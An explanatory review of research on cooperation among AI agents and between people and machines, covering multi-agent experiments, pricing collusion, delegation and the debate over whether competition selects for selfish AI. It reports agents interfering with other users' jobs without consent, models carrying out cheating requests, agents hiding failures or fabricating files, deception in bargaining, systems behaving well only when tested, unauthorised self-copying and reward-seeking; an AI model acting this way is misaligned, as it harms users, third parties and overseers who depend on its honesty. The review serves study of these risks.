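Tewolde and colleagues also tested whether changing the rules would make the same six models cooperate. Under repetition, a pair of players had an 80 percent chance of another round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players met new partners each round and saw how those partners had acted before. A fuller version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had acted. Under mediation, players could hand their decision to a neutral program that followed a published rule, such as cooperating only if everyone had delegated. Under contracts, they could agree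 in advance on payments that depended on what each player did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

The table shows payoffs averaged over the four games, on a scale where 0 percent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which users kept switching to the models that scored best.

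| Rule | Six models in equal numbers | After users switch to the best scorers |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, fuller history** | 23% | not calculated |
| **Reputation** | 32% | not calculated |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

As with the evolved robots, the rules determined which behaviour spread. Competition between models almost eliminated cooperation when no rules supported it, and made it nearly universal under repetition, mediation or contracts. In theory, all of these rules can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, so the differences in the middle column reflect how well the models used the rules.

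Reputation worked worst, as the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with newcomers who had no record. A simple label had more effect in the games of de Melo and colleagues, where the newer models cooperated 62 percent of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42 percent with those described as competitive. Models may therefore handle a summary of a partner's reputation better than a list of past moves, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

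### Agents that work for different people

Agents working for different people will often share something, such as a budget or a calendar. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this in 77 scenarios with up to five models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max. In one arrangement, a single agent served every user. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

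In the four settings, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers had to get their changes into a software release before a deadline, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups ordered food or booked trips together. The table gives results for the first three as a percentage of the best possible outcome. In the clinic, success meant booking the urgent patient in time and finding a new appointment for the patient who had to move. The clinic figures are for cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls.

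| | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Software release** | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic** | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

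Greed explains only part of this, because many agents did nothing in the runs with the computing budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents did something closer to defection, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did so. Yet runs with such interference usually achieved a higher total than runs of the same scenario without it, so a good group result does not show that individuals were treated well. The incident counts are less certain than the scores, because a Claude model judged whether there had been consent and its judgments were not checked against human ones.

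In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked urgent patients on a later day because they would not move a routine appointment. In 80 percent of cases where facts had arrived over several calls and the patient missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the information it needed. The researchers then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call. The success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. A single Opus 5 agent without these instructions achieved 84.3 percent.

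A lead agent instructed to put the most valuable jobs first also helped with the computing budget. Claude teams of four and eight with such a lead did better than a single agent, but the largest teams did not. Paliskara and colleagues caution that nobody may be able to appoint a lead when agents from different users meet.

Agents that are too similar can also waste a shared resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between services. With each of five models, the groups left some capacity unused. In two models that the researchers examined further, groups did much better when each agent was given a different number instead of the same one, although the agents chose each service about as often overall in both cases. Even if copies of one model have strong evolutionary reasons to help each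 other, they may still get in each other's way by making the same choice.

### Teams that cooperate with each other but not with the public

Giving all the agents one goal removes the conflict between users, but it doesn't ensure the team will protect other people. Earlier work by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that teams of agents produce more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent does. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. They compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models and about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement.

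In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which in this exercise was fatal if missed. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose between these safety and cost targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each would cost at least $1,080 per patient when averaged over all 100.

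Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model, than for a single agent, and about 35 points lower for teams of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. For the two less capable models, the gap was 5 points or less. But in a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So a developer cannot predict a team's behavior from the model's capability or from the team's results on another task.

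Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Each programmer worked on one part, and teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, less likely to notice that it would miss patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they noticed it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task. They explained much less in the news task, where the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

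Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a lead programmer who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. All the models came from one developer, so teams using other developers' models may behave differently.

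These agents had no conflicting goals and were not competing, yet their work would have harmed patients. Patients could not send the team a message or reward it for being careful. Cooperation within the team protected patients only when someone made one member responsible for protecting them.

### Programs that keep prices high

In markets, cooperation among machines can harm customers. Two sellers who can each keep a high price or undercut the other face a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping the high price is cooperation. When both sellers cooperate, customers, who are not players in the game, pay more.

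Many pricing programs use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge. If one program undercuts a rival, it wins customers until the rival's program detects the lower price and cuts its own. Profits then fall for both, and the first program lowers its estimate of what undercutting is worth. It returns to the high price, and the rival has an incentive to do the same. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes such a loop of monitoring and retaliation, and reports that independent Q-learning programs can reach prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Calvano and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

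Agents that learn from their own rewards can thus end up in mutual defection in one setting and in a stable cartel in another. *Institutional AI* reports that the stability of collusion between pricing programs depends on the timing of price changes and on what each program can observe. Companies run by profit-seeking language models with a lasting memory have also colluded by dividing markets between them, each specialising in certain goods, again without communicating directly. *Institutional AI* also describes online platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of the AI agents that people use for shopping.

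The methods that help learning agents cooperate could make this worse, because most of them strengthen reciprocity, which keeps the prices high. But collusion is fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents, and that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. If a seller expects undercutting to start a permanent price war, its patience plays the same role as the chance of another round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation was worthwhile when that chance was one half or more. With the same payoffs, a seller that values each round's profit at only 0.4 times that of the round before gets 5 in total from keeping the high price and about 5.7 from undercutting. One such impatient seller is enough to lower the price for all sellers' customers.

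## What happens when people and machines play together

Customers facing a cartel of pricing programs can only pay or go without. In other settings people are players too, and can help a machine that helps them or take advantage of it. Their choices also affect later machines, because developers train AI systems on records of human behaviour.

### How behaviour becomes training data

A developer trains a system on what people have done, people adjust to the system, and the developer trains the next version on their adjusted behaviour. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, compare this loop to biological evolution. For example, recommendation systems shape users' interests, and those interests shape later recommendations. When a program sorts people into categories, people change the details it uses, and the developer may have to retrain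 it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe organisations where staff act on a program's advice and their decisions become its new training data, which can make an unfair habit look like objective evidence.

The same loop could strengthen or weaken cooperation. If people return a machine's help, the records will link helping to higher reward, and later systems trained for reward will tend to help. If people exploit helpful machines, the records will link helping to lower reward. Experiments can test the human half of the loop by pairing people with a machine and recording what they do.

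### An algorithm that cooperated with people

Before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, built an algorithm to cooperate with people in repeated games. They first compared 25 existing algorithms. The best, S++, quickly learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but when it played people, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either. The researchers then enabled S++ to send and respond to short messages from a fixed list, and named the new version S# ("S sharp").

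S# starts with a set of ready-made strategies, which the researchers call experts. Some propose a plan for both players and punish a partner who departs from it, others follow such a plan without punishing, and one learns from the partner's moves. S# also keeps an aspiration level, *α*, which is the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It sets aside any expert that could not earn that much, and any that does not fit the partner's latest proposal. It follows one of the remaining experts for *m* rounds, sends the messages that go with it, and then updates its aspiration:

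new *α* = *λ*ᵐ × *α* + (1 − *λ*ᵐ) × *R*

Here *R* is the average payoff over those rounds, and *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the aspiration changes. Suppose *λ*ᵐ is 0.9 and S# starts a prisoner's dilemma (payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0) with an aspiration of 4 points per round, which it can reach only by exploiting its partner. If both defect, each earns 1 and the aspiration falls to 3.7. After four such updates it is just below 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, so experts that propose cooperation become acceptable. S++ learns to exploit partners who tolerate it, but accepts fair terms when exploitation fails.

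Crandall and colleagues tested S# in three studies with 220 participants, who played 472 games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, on a computer that hid their partner's identity. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated more than either kind of pair. They rarely stopped cooperating once they had started, and they usually did what their messages proposed, while many people stopped cooperating or broke their word. The researchers estimate that pairs of people could have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had been equally loyal and honest.

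Many participants could not tell S# from a human player, so the result shows that a machine can win people's cooperation, but not that it can do so when people know it is a machine.

### Partners that people know to be machines

Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot, and varied which one participants believed they were playing with. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when the researchers told participants they were playing with a bot. Researchers call people's tendency to cooperate less with machines the machine penalty.

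Some of the penalty comes from a greater willingness to exploit. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) reports that people cooperated 52 percent of the time with humans and 49 percent with AI agents, a gap small enough to be chance. Participants also predicted their partner's choice. Among those who defected, 29.5 percent of those playing with a human expected their partner to cooperate, compared with 40.6 percent of those playing with an AI agent. People therefore tried to exploit a partner they expected to cooperate in about 14 percent of all choices with humans and 21 percent with AI. Yasseri and colleagues add that people report less guilt about exploiting machines.

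How people treat artificial agents depends on the setting. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that people exploit them in some cultures but not in others. According to *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), when people see only anonymous group totals, the group's behaviour predicts how much they cooperate, but the label "human" or "AI" does not.

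In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a machine's personality affects how people cooperate with it. Their 1,152 participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchanged messages before choosing. The researchers told them whether their partners were humans or machines. The machines were language-model agents instructed to be cooperative, selfish or fair. Cooperative agents tried to help the human, selfish agents maximised their own payoff, and fair agents balanced the two interests, slightly favouring their own.

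Only the fair agents won as much cooperation as human partners. People cooperated less with the cooperative agents, which almost never defected, than with the fair agents, which sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected. People also broke their own promises more often to any kind of machine than to other people. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve in which human cooperation was highest when agents occasionally broke promises. But the curve combines three agent personalities that differ in many other ways, so it does not show that a broken promise makes people cooperate. Fear of retaliation is also unlikely to explain why people cooperated more with the fair agents, because participants never expected to meet the same partner again. The best predictor of people's cooperation was how much they thought other participants were cooperating. These beliefs were polarised for the cooperative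 agents, with some participants expecting others to return the agents' help and some expecting others to exploit it.

People cooperate more readily with a machine when they can talk to it and will meet it again. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either GPT-5.2 or another person. Players earned 30 each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other got nothing. After every round there was an 80 percent chance of another. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, a player earns 150 on average by always cooperating and 105 by always defecting, so cooperation was the better choice for a player who expected the other to cooperate too.

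Participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 percent of rounds without messages and in 84 percent when they could chat once before each game. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. When people chatted before every round, they cooperated about 8 points less with a human partner than with the AI, though this gap was no longer clear in the last three games. GPT-5.2 usually opened by cooperating and then played tit-for-tat, and when cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. One conversation may have been enough because GPT-5.2 was predictable and punished defection.

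### The collective-risk dilemma

Some dangers, such as a pandemic, threaten a whole group unless enough of its members act. Researchers study such dangers with the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which each member of a group starts with some money and decides whether to contribute part of it. If the contributions reach a target, everyone keeps what they have left. If they fall short, everyone loses everything with probability *r*.

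In *The art of compensation*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) used a version with groups of six, in which at least three members had to contribute for the group to succeed. Each member starts with 1 and can contribute *c*, and *r* is the risk of losing everything if the group fails. A member who keeps the money expects 1 if the group succeeds and 1 − *r* if it fails. A contributor expects *c* less in either case. The table shows these payoffs when *c* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.9.

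| Other members who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping the money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 or more | 0.9 | 1 |

A member gains from contributing only if that contribution takes the group to the target. Everyone would rather have others reach it, so people have a reason to contribute less when they can rely on machines to contribute.

Terrucha and colleagues simulated 100 adaptive players, standing in for people, who tended to copy whichever choice was earning more. They played in groups with artificial agents whose behaviour never changed. In the model, a group's artificial agents either all contribute, with probability *p*, or all keep their money. Take a group of three people and three agents in which two of the people contribute. The third person's contribution matters only if the agents fail to contribute, so the expected gain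 from making it is

(1 − *p*) × *r* − *c*

When failure carries a 90 percent risk of losing everything, a person's net gain from contributing is 0.35 if the agents contribute half the time, but −0.01 if they contribute nine times in ten. A self-interested person therefore stops contributing when the agents are that reliable.

In the simulations, at high risk, adaptive players contributed when the agents were unreliable and stopped when they were reliable. Very reliable agents could reach the target by themselves. But at intermediate reliability, the players had stopped contributing and the agents still failed fairly often, so groups did worse than with less reliable agents. In groups of two people and four agents, the people never contributed.

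When the risk was low, players contributed little anyway, and adding artificial agents raised the groups' success. When the risk was high, adding agents to a group that could already reach the target left its success unchanged or reduced it. The model's players only copied success, while real people may also contribute out of habit or conscience, but the model shows how dependable machines could weaken human cooperation even if no one wants to harm the group.

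### Delegating the decision to an agent

People can also let an agent play for them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested this with groups of six. Each member started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 units in total, everyone had a 90 percent chance of losing what they had left.

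| Who made the contributions | Number of groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
| Six agents that people picked from a list | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents that people programmed | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

The researchers suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because a person who sets up an agent before the game cannot hold back later out of anger or fear of betrayal. But the sample is small. If the eight groups with programmed agents had succeeded at the human rate, fewer than two would have had a different result. The mixed groups did little better than people alone, although their agents came from groups that had succeeded. In the mixed groups that failed, 80 percent of the human players believed that people had contributed more than the agents, but the agents had contributed slightly more. Most people who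 had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time.

Delegation did less well in a larger experiment by Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*. It put 460 people in groups of four, each with a target of 80 coins and a 50 percent risk of losing what they had kept if the group missed it. A member who gave half of their 40 coins in a successful group kept 20, the same as the average for a member who gave nothing in a failed group, so taking the risk was not clearly a mistake. When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4 per round, 91 percent of groups playing for themselves reached the target, against about half of the groups that delegated to artificial agents. The agents contributed something in more rounds, but their owners could not correct them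 during the game, and group totals ended well above or below the target.

The researchers then announced a surprise second game. People whose agents had failed in the first game reprogrammed them to contribute more. Groups that had failed while playing for themselves tended to contribute less the second time, though there were only seven such groups. Delegation may therefore help people persist after a failure while making any single attempt less accurate.

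### Delegation and dishonesty

An agent that follows its user's wishes can harm other people. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed participants ten die rolls and paid them more for reporting higher numbers, so they could earn more by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it. The table shows the approximate share who were honest, which was nearly the same in two experiments with about 1,400 participants in total.

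| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By giving the program a rule for each number | 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% |

People cheated more when they did not have to spell out the lie. By setting a dial, they could ask for profit and leave the method to the machine.

In later experiments, participants gave written instructions to people and to four language models. In the die-roll task, participants did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to, but the machines complied much more often. Across this task and one about tax evasion, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. The models carried out about 95 percent in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax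 task, where the unpaid tax would have gone to the Red Cross. A general reminder about honesty had little effect on most models. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so current systems may refuse more often.

When participants could choose an agent based on its past reports, they preferred dishonest ones, and they were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. If customers choose the same way, demand will favour the spread of machines that cheat for their users.

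Agents can also deceive the people they work for. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on tasks that they could not complete as instructed. The models typically hid the failure, for example by guessing a result or fabricating a file, and telling them not to do so reduced this only slightly. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that language-model agents used strategic deception in simulated bargaining, and warned that the same could happen wherever companies train and deploy agents to maximise financial gain.

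### What short experiments can say about change over decades

Han and colleagues propose a research programme, which they call social physics, to study how human and machine behaviour change together over long periods. It would apply evolutionary game theory, models of cultural change and simulations with language models to populations of people and machines. Its topics include cooperation, delegation, language, and the regulation of AI companies. They list the link between short experiments and long-term change as an open question.

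Existing models give conflicting results on whether artificial agents that always cooperate help people to cooperate. In some models that Han and colleagues review, a small share of these agents is enough to stabilise cooperation in a whole population, but in the collective-risk model they can cause people to stop contributing. The models differ in their payoffs and in how strongly players copy success. Most also treat artificial agents as independent of one another, although one company may own many of them and a single update could change them all at once.

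An experiment measures one step in a process that may repeat many times. Suppose the difference between 52 and 49 percent cooperation were real, and cooperation fell by the same proportion with each new generation of AI systems. After ten generations it would be about 29 percent. If people instead got used to machines, or began to punish anyone who exploited them, the decline could stop after the first step. An experiment this short cannot distinguish these possibilities, and an effect too small to detect in one session could still matter over decades.

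Some experiments look beyond the immediate result. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles with automatic braking or steering. The researchers continued the experiment after the assistance was off and found effects on reciprocity that driving performance alone would not have revealed. Terrucha and colleagues came closest to the full loop of coevolution with a surprise second game, in which people reprogrammed their agents after seeing what the agents had done. But this happened only once, and each person changed only their own agent.

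The experiments mainly show how people respond to a given machine while they can still stop dealing with it. They are much weaker evidence about which machines people will face later, because no company in the experiments was competing to replace a fair agent with a more profitable one.

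## Whether competition favours AI that serves itself

Developers retire AI systems that don't sell and keep improving those that do. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this competition will favour systems that serve themselves at people's expense, even if nobody wants such systems. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that people choose which systems to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate, and that breeding can produce obedience as easily as selfishness.

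### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems differ from one another, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others.
2. Companies and armed forces compete so hard that this selection, more than the intentions of designers, will determine what AI systems are like.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, such as gathering resources, deceiving others and avoiding being switched off.
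4. The mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature, such as kinship and reciprocity, will not protect people from systems far more capable than they are.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably act against human interests. He gives the example of companies that tell their agents "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". An agent with the looser instruction can do everything the law-abiding agent can, and it can also break the law when it is unlikely to be caught. If customers see only the profits, they will prefer it. Similarly, a company can drop a system that does one separate job more easily than one that runs half its operations, so the second is more likely to survive even if it is no better.

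"Selfish" has more than one meaning in this debate. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. He includes many cases in which an AI system takes over a person's job. Boudry and Friederich apply the word literally only to systems that understand their own situation and whose unconditional goals include their own survival. A translation program that puts translators out of work could be selfish in Hendrycks's sense but not in theirs. Competition can easily favour programs like that, but this doesn't show that it favours programs that would resist being switched off.

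### How Darwinian the development of AI is

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the first premise's conditions for natural selection, which come from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Hendrycks illustrates these conditions with web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as it became slow and incompatible with websites, and Microsoft moved to a new browser built on the same technology as its rival, Chrome. But the winning browser also worked better for its users, so the example supports optimists too.

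A process can meet Lewontin's minimum conditions and still barely resemble evolution in the wild. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how close each population is to the standard case. The table shows the dimensions on which Boudry and Friederich think AI differs most from that case.

| Dimension | Standard Darwinian evolution | Development of AI |
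|---|---|---|
| **Size of changes** | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| **Source of changes** | Random mutation and recombination | Largely engineers who can partly predict the effects |
| **Inheritance** | From a few parents | From many sources, including competitors' systems |
| **Selection** | Blind | By people with aims and foresight |

Other dimensions include how accurate copying is, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and how smooth the "fitness landscape" is, meaning whether small changes in design usually make only small differences to success.

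These dimensions matter because natural selection builds complex traits by accumulating many small improvements in one line of descent. If engineers replace a whole design, a slight tendency towards selfishness may disappear before it can grow. Boudry and Friederich note that Hendrycks does not specify whether AI's variation will come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers. Copying errors may supply little of it. Even DNA copying in animals and plants produces at most about one mutation per ten billion letters in each generation.

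They also argue that selection has less effect when companies borrow each other's improvements, because their systems' lines of descent become mixed. But borrowing can also spread harmful traits. Bacteria exchange genes, which speeds the spread of antibiotic resistance. A training technique that raised profits but made systems more deceptive could spread between companies in the same way.

Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent agents the most important dimension. Lewontin's conditions hold whether a cold winter or a farmer determines which sheep have lambs, but the farmer's flock will have different traits from the wild one. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks establishes that AI systems undergo selection in Lewontin's broad sense, then draws a conclusion that follows only if the selection is blind.

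### Domestication

In blind evolution, an animal that protects itself and gathers resources will leave more offspring in almost any environment. Under domestication, the breeder decides which animals reproduce. Ruthless competition made many kinds of dog docile, because people bred them for obedience and low aggression, and dogs that threatened people were often killed or kept from breeding.

Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are still domesticated, in the sense that people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-5 came from such decisions, not from GPT-4 copying itself and competing with other models. They expect developers to try to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or a desire for dominance, which would put those traits at a disadvantage. They also quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who predicts that systems that serve people slightly better will multiply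 with each generation.

But they warn that a domesticated system need not be safe. Domestication means that people control reproduction, and people have also bred dogs to fight. A military that selected AI systems for lethality would be domesticating them too. A breeder's interests can also conflict with everyone else's. Participants in the study by Köbis and colleagues, for example, preferred dishonest agents. An agent that cheats strangers for its owner is well domesticated but still harms the strangers. The comparison with dogs therefore better addresses the fear that machines will serve themselves than the fear that they will serve their owners at the public's expense.

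Competition can also lead companies to a result none of them wanted, and racing each other may make each less careful than it would be alone. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this problem, but argue that a ruthless market need not produce the traits that blind selection does. They compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, which also carry risks.

A more direct objection is that a selfish system could pass the breeder's tests by pretending to be docile. Boudry and Friederich consider this argument nearly circular, since a system would have to be selfish already to have a reason to pretend. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers ever selecting effectively against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

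Their reply weakens the claim that selection creates selfishness, but selfishness could still arise in some other way and selection could then protect it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate systems would misuse their access to a customer's accounts, and half of these behave well whenever they detect a test. A developer who tests all 1,000 and discards the 50 that fail reduces the share of bad systems from 10 percent to about 5. But the test can't detect the remaining bad systems, so repeating it won't remove them. If they also earn slightly more than honest systems, their share will grow again.

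### What happens if people lose control of the copying

Hendrycks's fourth premise, about the limits of natural cooperation, matters most if people stop controlling which systems get copied. While people have that control, systems can evolve to be helpful without being related to them or expecting favours from them, just as sheepdogs became helpful because shepherds bred the helpful ones.

Without that control, kinship offers people no protection, and reciprocity works only while they have something to offer. Suppose that helping people costs a system *c* in each round, that people's help is worth *v* to it, and that they stop helping for good once it defects. If *w* is again the probability of another round, a system that always helps earns (*v* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) on average, while one that defects at once earns *v* and then nothing. Helping is at least as good for the system if

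*w* × *v* ≥ *c*

If *w* is 0.9 and *c* is 1, people's help must be worth at least 1.11 to the system. That help may be worth almost nothing to a system that can repair, power and copy itself. In that case, even the certainty of future dealings with people gives it no reason to cooperate. Lo and Zhao model how the outcome changes as the system depends less on people.

Biologists say that domestic animals "go feral" when they escape human control and choose their own mates again. AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves without human supervision. If the copies also varied and competed for computing time and money, blind selection could begin, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could gravely endanger human societies. The boundary between domestic and feral is not sharp, and many biologists consider even house cats incompletely domesticated because most choose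 their own mates.

Boudry and Friederich add that AI systems outside human control might not evolve blindly either, because a capable system could plan its own successors. That would remove one reason to expect selfishness, but the successors would not necessarily help people. Breeders made dogs docile because they wanted docile dogs, and a system that chose its successors would likewise select for whatever it wanted, which might or might not include human welfare.

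### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

In *Reply to Boudry*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their earlier paper warning about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can evolve by natural selection. That paper distinguished two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people choose which systems to copy. In the ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce and compete in the open, and whatever spreads best becomes common.

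In a letter to the journal, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution, as in the ecosystem scenario, would be a serious threat, but he thought the three had overstated how close it was. In the title, he called AI "domesticated, not feral". The two sides also disagree about whether people are safe until that scenario begins.

Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even while people are fully in control. As AI systems become more complex, breeders can judge them only by their outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin describing the same limit, that breeders can act "only on external and visible characters".

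Suppose a system fails dangerously at random, on average once in every 10,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the developer would need about 30,000 tests. If customers then give the system a million tasks, it will fail about 100 times. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the failure occurs only in situations that the developer never thought to test, more tests of the same kind won't help.

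This is a good reason to distrust a breeder's assurances, but it doesn't show that breeding makes systems selfish. Selection makes a rare failure more common only if the failure helps the system spread, or accompanies another trait that does. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that controlled breeding can end in disaster, which Boudry and Friederich never denied, than to Hendrycks's third premise.

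Boudry suggested that deception might emerge from training instead of evolution. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over people wherever it comes from, and could help the systems gain the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. They also cite findings that current systems can copy themselves without authorisation. They do not attribute this ability to evolution, but think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

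Müller and colleagues had compared the danger to a "Wuhan moment", after the city where COVID-19 first appeared. Both sides agree that the virus evolved in animals before it reached people, whereas AI may be only at the start of such a process. Müller and colleagues say their comparison was about prevention. Scientists knew how new diseases could pass from animals to people, and stricter regulation could have made transmission by each route less likely.

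Their case for acting now relies on the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They add that society should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. This goes further than the declaration, whose "cost-effective" condition still requires comparing costs with benefits. They also cite the "intuition" shared by Hendrycks and their team, which includes a founder of the theory of major evolutionary transitions. Boudry has a different intuition, and neither side offers a measurement that could settle how near the danger is.

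### Selection during training

Selection already happens during the training of a single model, where researchers can measure it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many copies of a model, carry the copies whose actions earned a reward into the next round and drop the rest. Customers select in a similar way when they give the next job to the copy that completed the last one. The paper represents all such procedures by *p*_H, the frequency with which each action earns a reward in each situation. *p*_H does not specify who judges the action or by what standard.

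People also test and train agents in closed environments called sandboxes, where an automatic scorer may check only whether the agent completed the task. The agent then earns a reward for completing the task even when a person would have wanted it to stop.

Imagine two variants of an agent. The careful one stops in the one situation in ten where finishing the task would hurt someone, and the reckless one always finishes. Human judges reward stopping in that situation, while the sandbox scorer does not. If the number of copies of each variant grows in proportion to its rewards, then in every round

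new ratio of careful to reckless = old ratio × (reward rate of careful ÷ reward rate of reckless)

The table shows what happens if the two start in equal numbers.

| | Human judges | Sandbox scorer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward rate of the careful variant** | 100% | 90% |
| **Reward rate of the reckless variant** | 90% | 100% |
| **Careful share after 20 rounds** | 89% | 11% |

People built the sandbox and control all the copying in it, so the agents are domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition. Yet the reckless variant takes over, even though it deceives no one and has no wish to survive. Breeders with foresight produce docile agents only if they measure docility.

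Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to measure such pressures in real training. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait. The researchers tested the method on several training procedures and models. The method predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks.

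One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which an AI works out what its grader will reward and does that. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

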